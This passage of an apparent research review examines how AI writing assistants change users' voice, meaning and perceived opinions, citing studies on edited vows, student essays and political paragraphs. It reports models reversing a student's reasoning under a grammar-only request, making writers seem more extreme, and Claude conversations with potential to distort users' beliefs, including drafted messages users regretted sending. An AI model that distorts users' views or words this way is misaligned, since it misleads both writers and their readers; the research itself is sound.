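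The other possible explanation is that people don't notice traces of the model's style. Participants removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" were far more common in the model's text than in the participants' own, but participants removed each of them only about twice. One person editing wedding vows changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and left most of the rest alone. The edited vows were slightly less similar to that person's own writing than the original draft, and their score from the AI detector Pangram didn't change.

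The design may also have encouraged favorable ratings. To discourage careless work, the researchers told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, which gave participants a reason to say the edited drafts sounded like them. (Everyone received the bonus.) Participants also had little at stake, since no one would hear the vows.

People may fail to notice some traces of the model's style and not mind others. To find out, researchers could highlight the remaining traces and ask each participant which ones they would change. Removing most of them would show that people hadn't noticed them, and leaving them in would show that they didn't mind. Baumler and colleagues suggest showing users such traces but worry that this could amount to telling people how to sound like themselves.

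Friends and relatives might also notice a difference that the writer misses. The study included no readers, and the experiments on author-tuned text involved acclaimed authors rather than people the readers knew.

### Noticing the change and accepting it

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people noticed a loss of voice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

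Heavy users of the model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access to it did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The share of neutral essays was also 68.9% higher among heavy users, so the model may have changed their arguments as well as their voice.

The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money, or little interest in the essay, may have been more likely to let the model write it, which could explain some of the neutrality and satisfaction. The study also had too few heavy users to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. Nobody asked participants whether they had wanted the essay to be in their own voice, so it is unclear whether the first condition held.

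In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each came with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

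Sometimes an edit changed the meaning. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, since the perks didn't outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to revise for grammar, Claude kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

The researchers conclude that models alter meaning even when asked for minimal or grammatical edits, but their prompts make this less surprising. Their prompt for a "minimal" edit asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. When they asked only for grammar corrections and left out the expert's feedback, the average shift in meaning was tiny, between 0.010 and 0.013 on one embedding measure. Including the feedback roughly tripled the shift for Gemini and GPT. Some of that feedback concerned claims and evidence, which gave the models a reason to change more than grammar. Users who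 want to keep their voice may therefore do better to request narrow edits.

Satisfaction with a text doesn't show that its author accepts every change in it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this more directly. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues, then were given an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. They made edits only 23% of the time, and they preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

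About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and their views 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, and on average they rated the acceptability of such a change at 35 out of 100, but they often chose the text that contained it.

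The writers may not have noticed such effects, so Röttger and colleagues warned a new group about them. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it. But they described only what AI tends to do, not how readers had judged each writer's own paragraphs. The experiment therefore tested the effect of knowing about a general risk, rather than of noticing a particular change.

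A further experiment suggests why people accept changes they dislike. The researchers generated several AI paragraphs and chose the one that readers were predicted to see as closest in stance to the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration of views by 54.6%, but it also made the writers seem less clear and confident than the usual AI version, and the share who preferred the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A user can object to one change and still keep the text because they like the rest. The fourth condition should therefore apply to each change separately, because otherwise one feature the user likes would excuse every other change the model made.

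### Harm without a complaint

Users may also object to a model's wording only after they have sent it to someone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some, users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

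In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average, so a thumbs-up doesn't rule out later regret. But the paper describes the regretted messages as a pattern and doesn't report how common they were, and the senders may have regretted what they said more than how they said it.

Some users may never object to the default voice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI suggestions nudged people's opinions, even when they ignored the suggestions, and few realized it. If taste in writing can shift in the same way, users may come to think of the default voice as their own. Their answers when asked whether they object would then reflect the model's influence as well as their own wishes.

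The default may also harm people other than the user. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that a society can lose something valuable even when AI helps each individual. Differences in language reflect differences in background and thinking, and groups that reason in varied ways often solve problems better than groups of the most capable individuals. Because huge numbers of people rely on a few similar models, their writing becomes more alike, and that writing then influences other people and later models.

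Sourati and colleagues also cite research in which AI polishing made it harder to predict writers' age, gender, personality or politics from their texts. They give the example of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, whose writing can show early signs, such as missing articles and repetition, that an assistant could remove.

An obvious objection is that each user got an acceptable text. People have no duty to write distinctive emails, and anyone who wants to sound more fluent is entitled to. Sourati and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that too much variety makes coordination harder, that a standard style can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects, and that hiding personal traits can protect privacy. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker. Someone applying for a job in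 a second language might use AI mainly for that effect.

But a choice that suits each person can still leave everyone worse off, so the reply doesn't settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a team of 50 gains 10 points by sending polished emails but takes 0.3 points from each of the other 49, who can no longer tell who is worried and who is merely being polite. If everyone polishes, each person gains 10 points and loses 14.7, yet no one has a reason to stop alone or to complain about their own emails. If the loss to each colleague is only 0.1 points, though, everyone comes out 5.1 points ahead. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the size of this harm, which no one has measured.

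The evidence that writing is becoming more uniform is stronger than the evidence that this does harm. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports a University of Southern California study in which the diversity of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the cause but doesn't prove it. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues provides stronger evidence of cause because it compared texts from the same writers. Readers' impressions of the writers varied less with AI assistance on 22 of 29 measures. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained the most apparent confidence, which made it harder for readers to tell which writers were sure.

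The model's default can mislead readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted slightly more to AI-assisted writers than to unassisted ones, a difference of 1.56 pence out of 20. The difference was largest where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, so readers were giving extra trust to an impression the model had partly created.

Models that were better at matching a requested voice would help users who now get the default when they want something else, but they might not make writing much more varied. If most people still chose the polished version, as the writers in the political study did, their texts would keep growing more alike even though they got the version they wanted.
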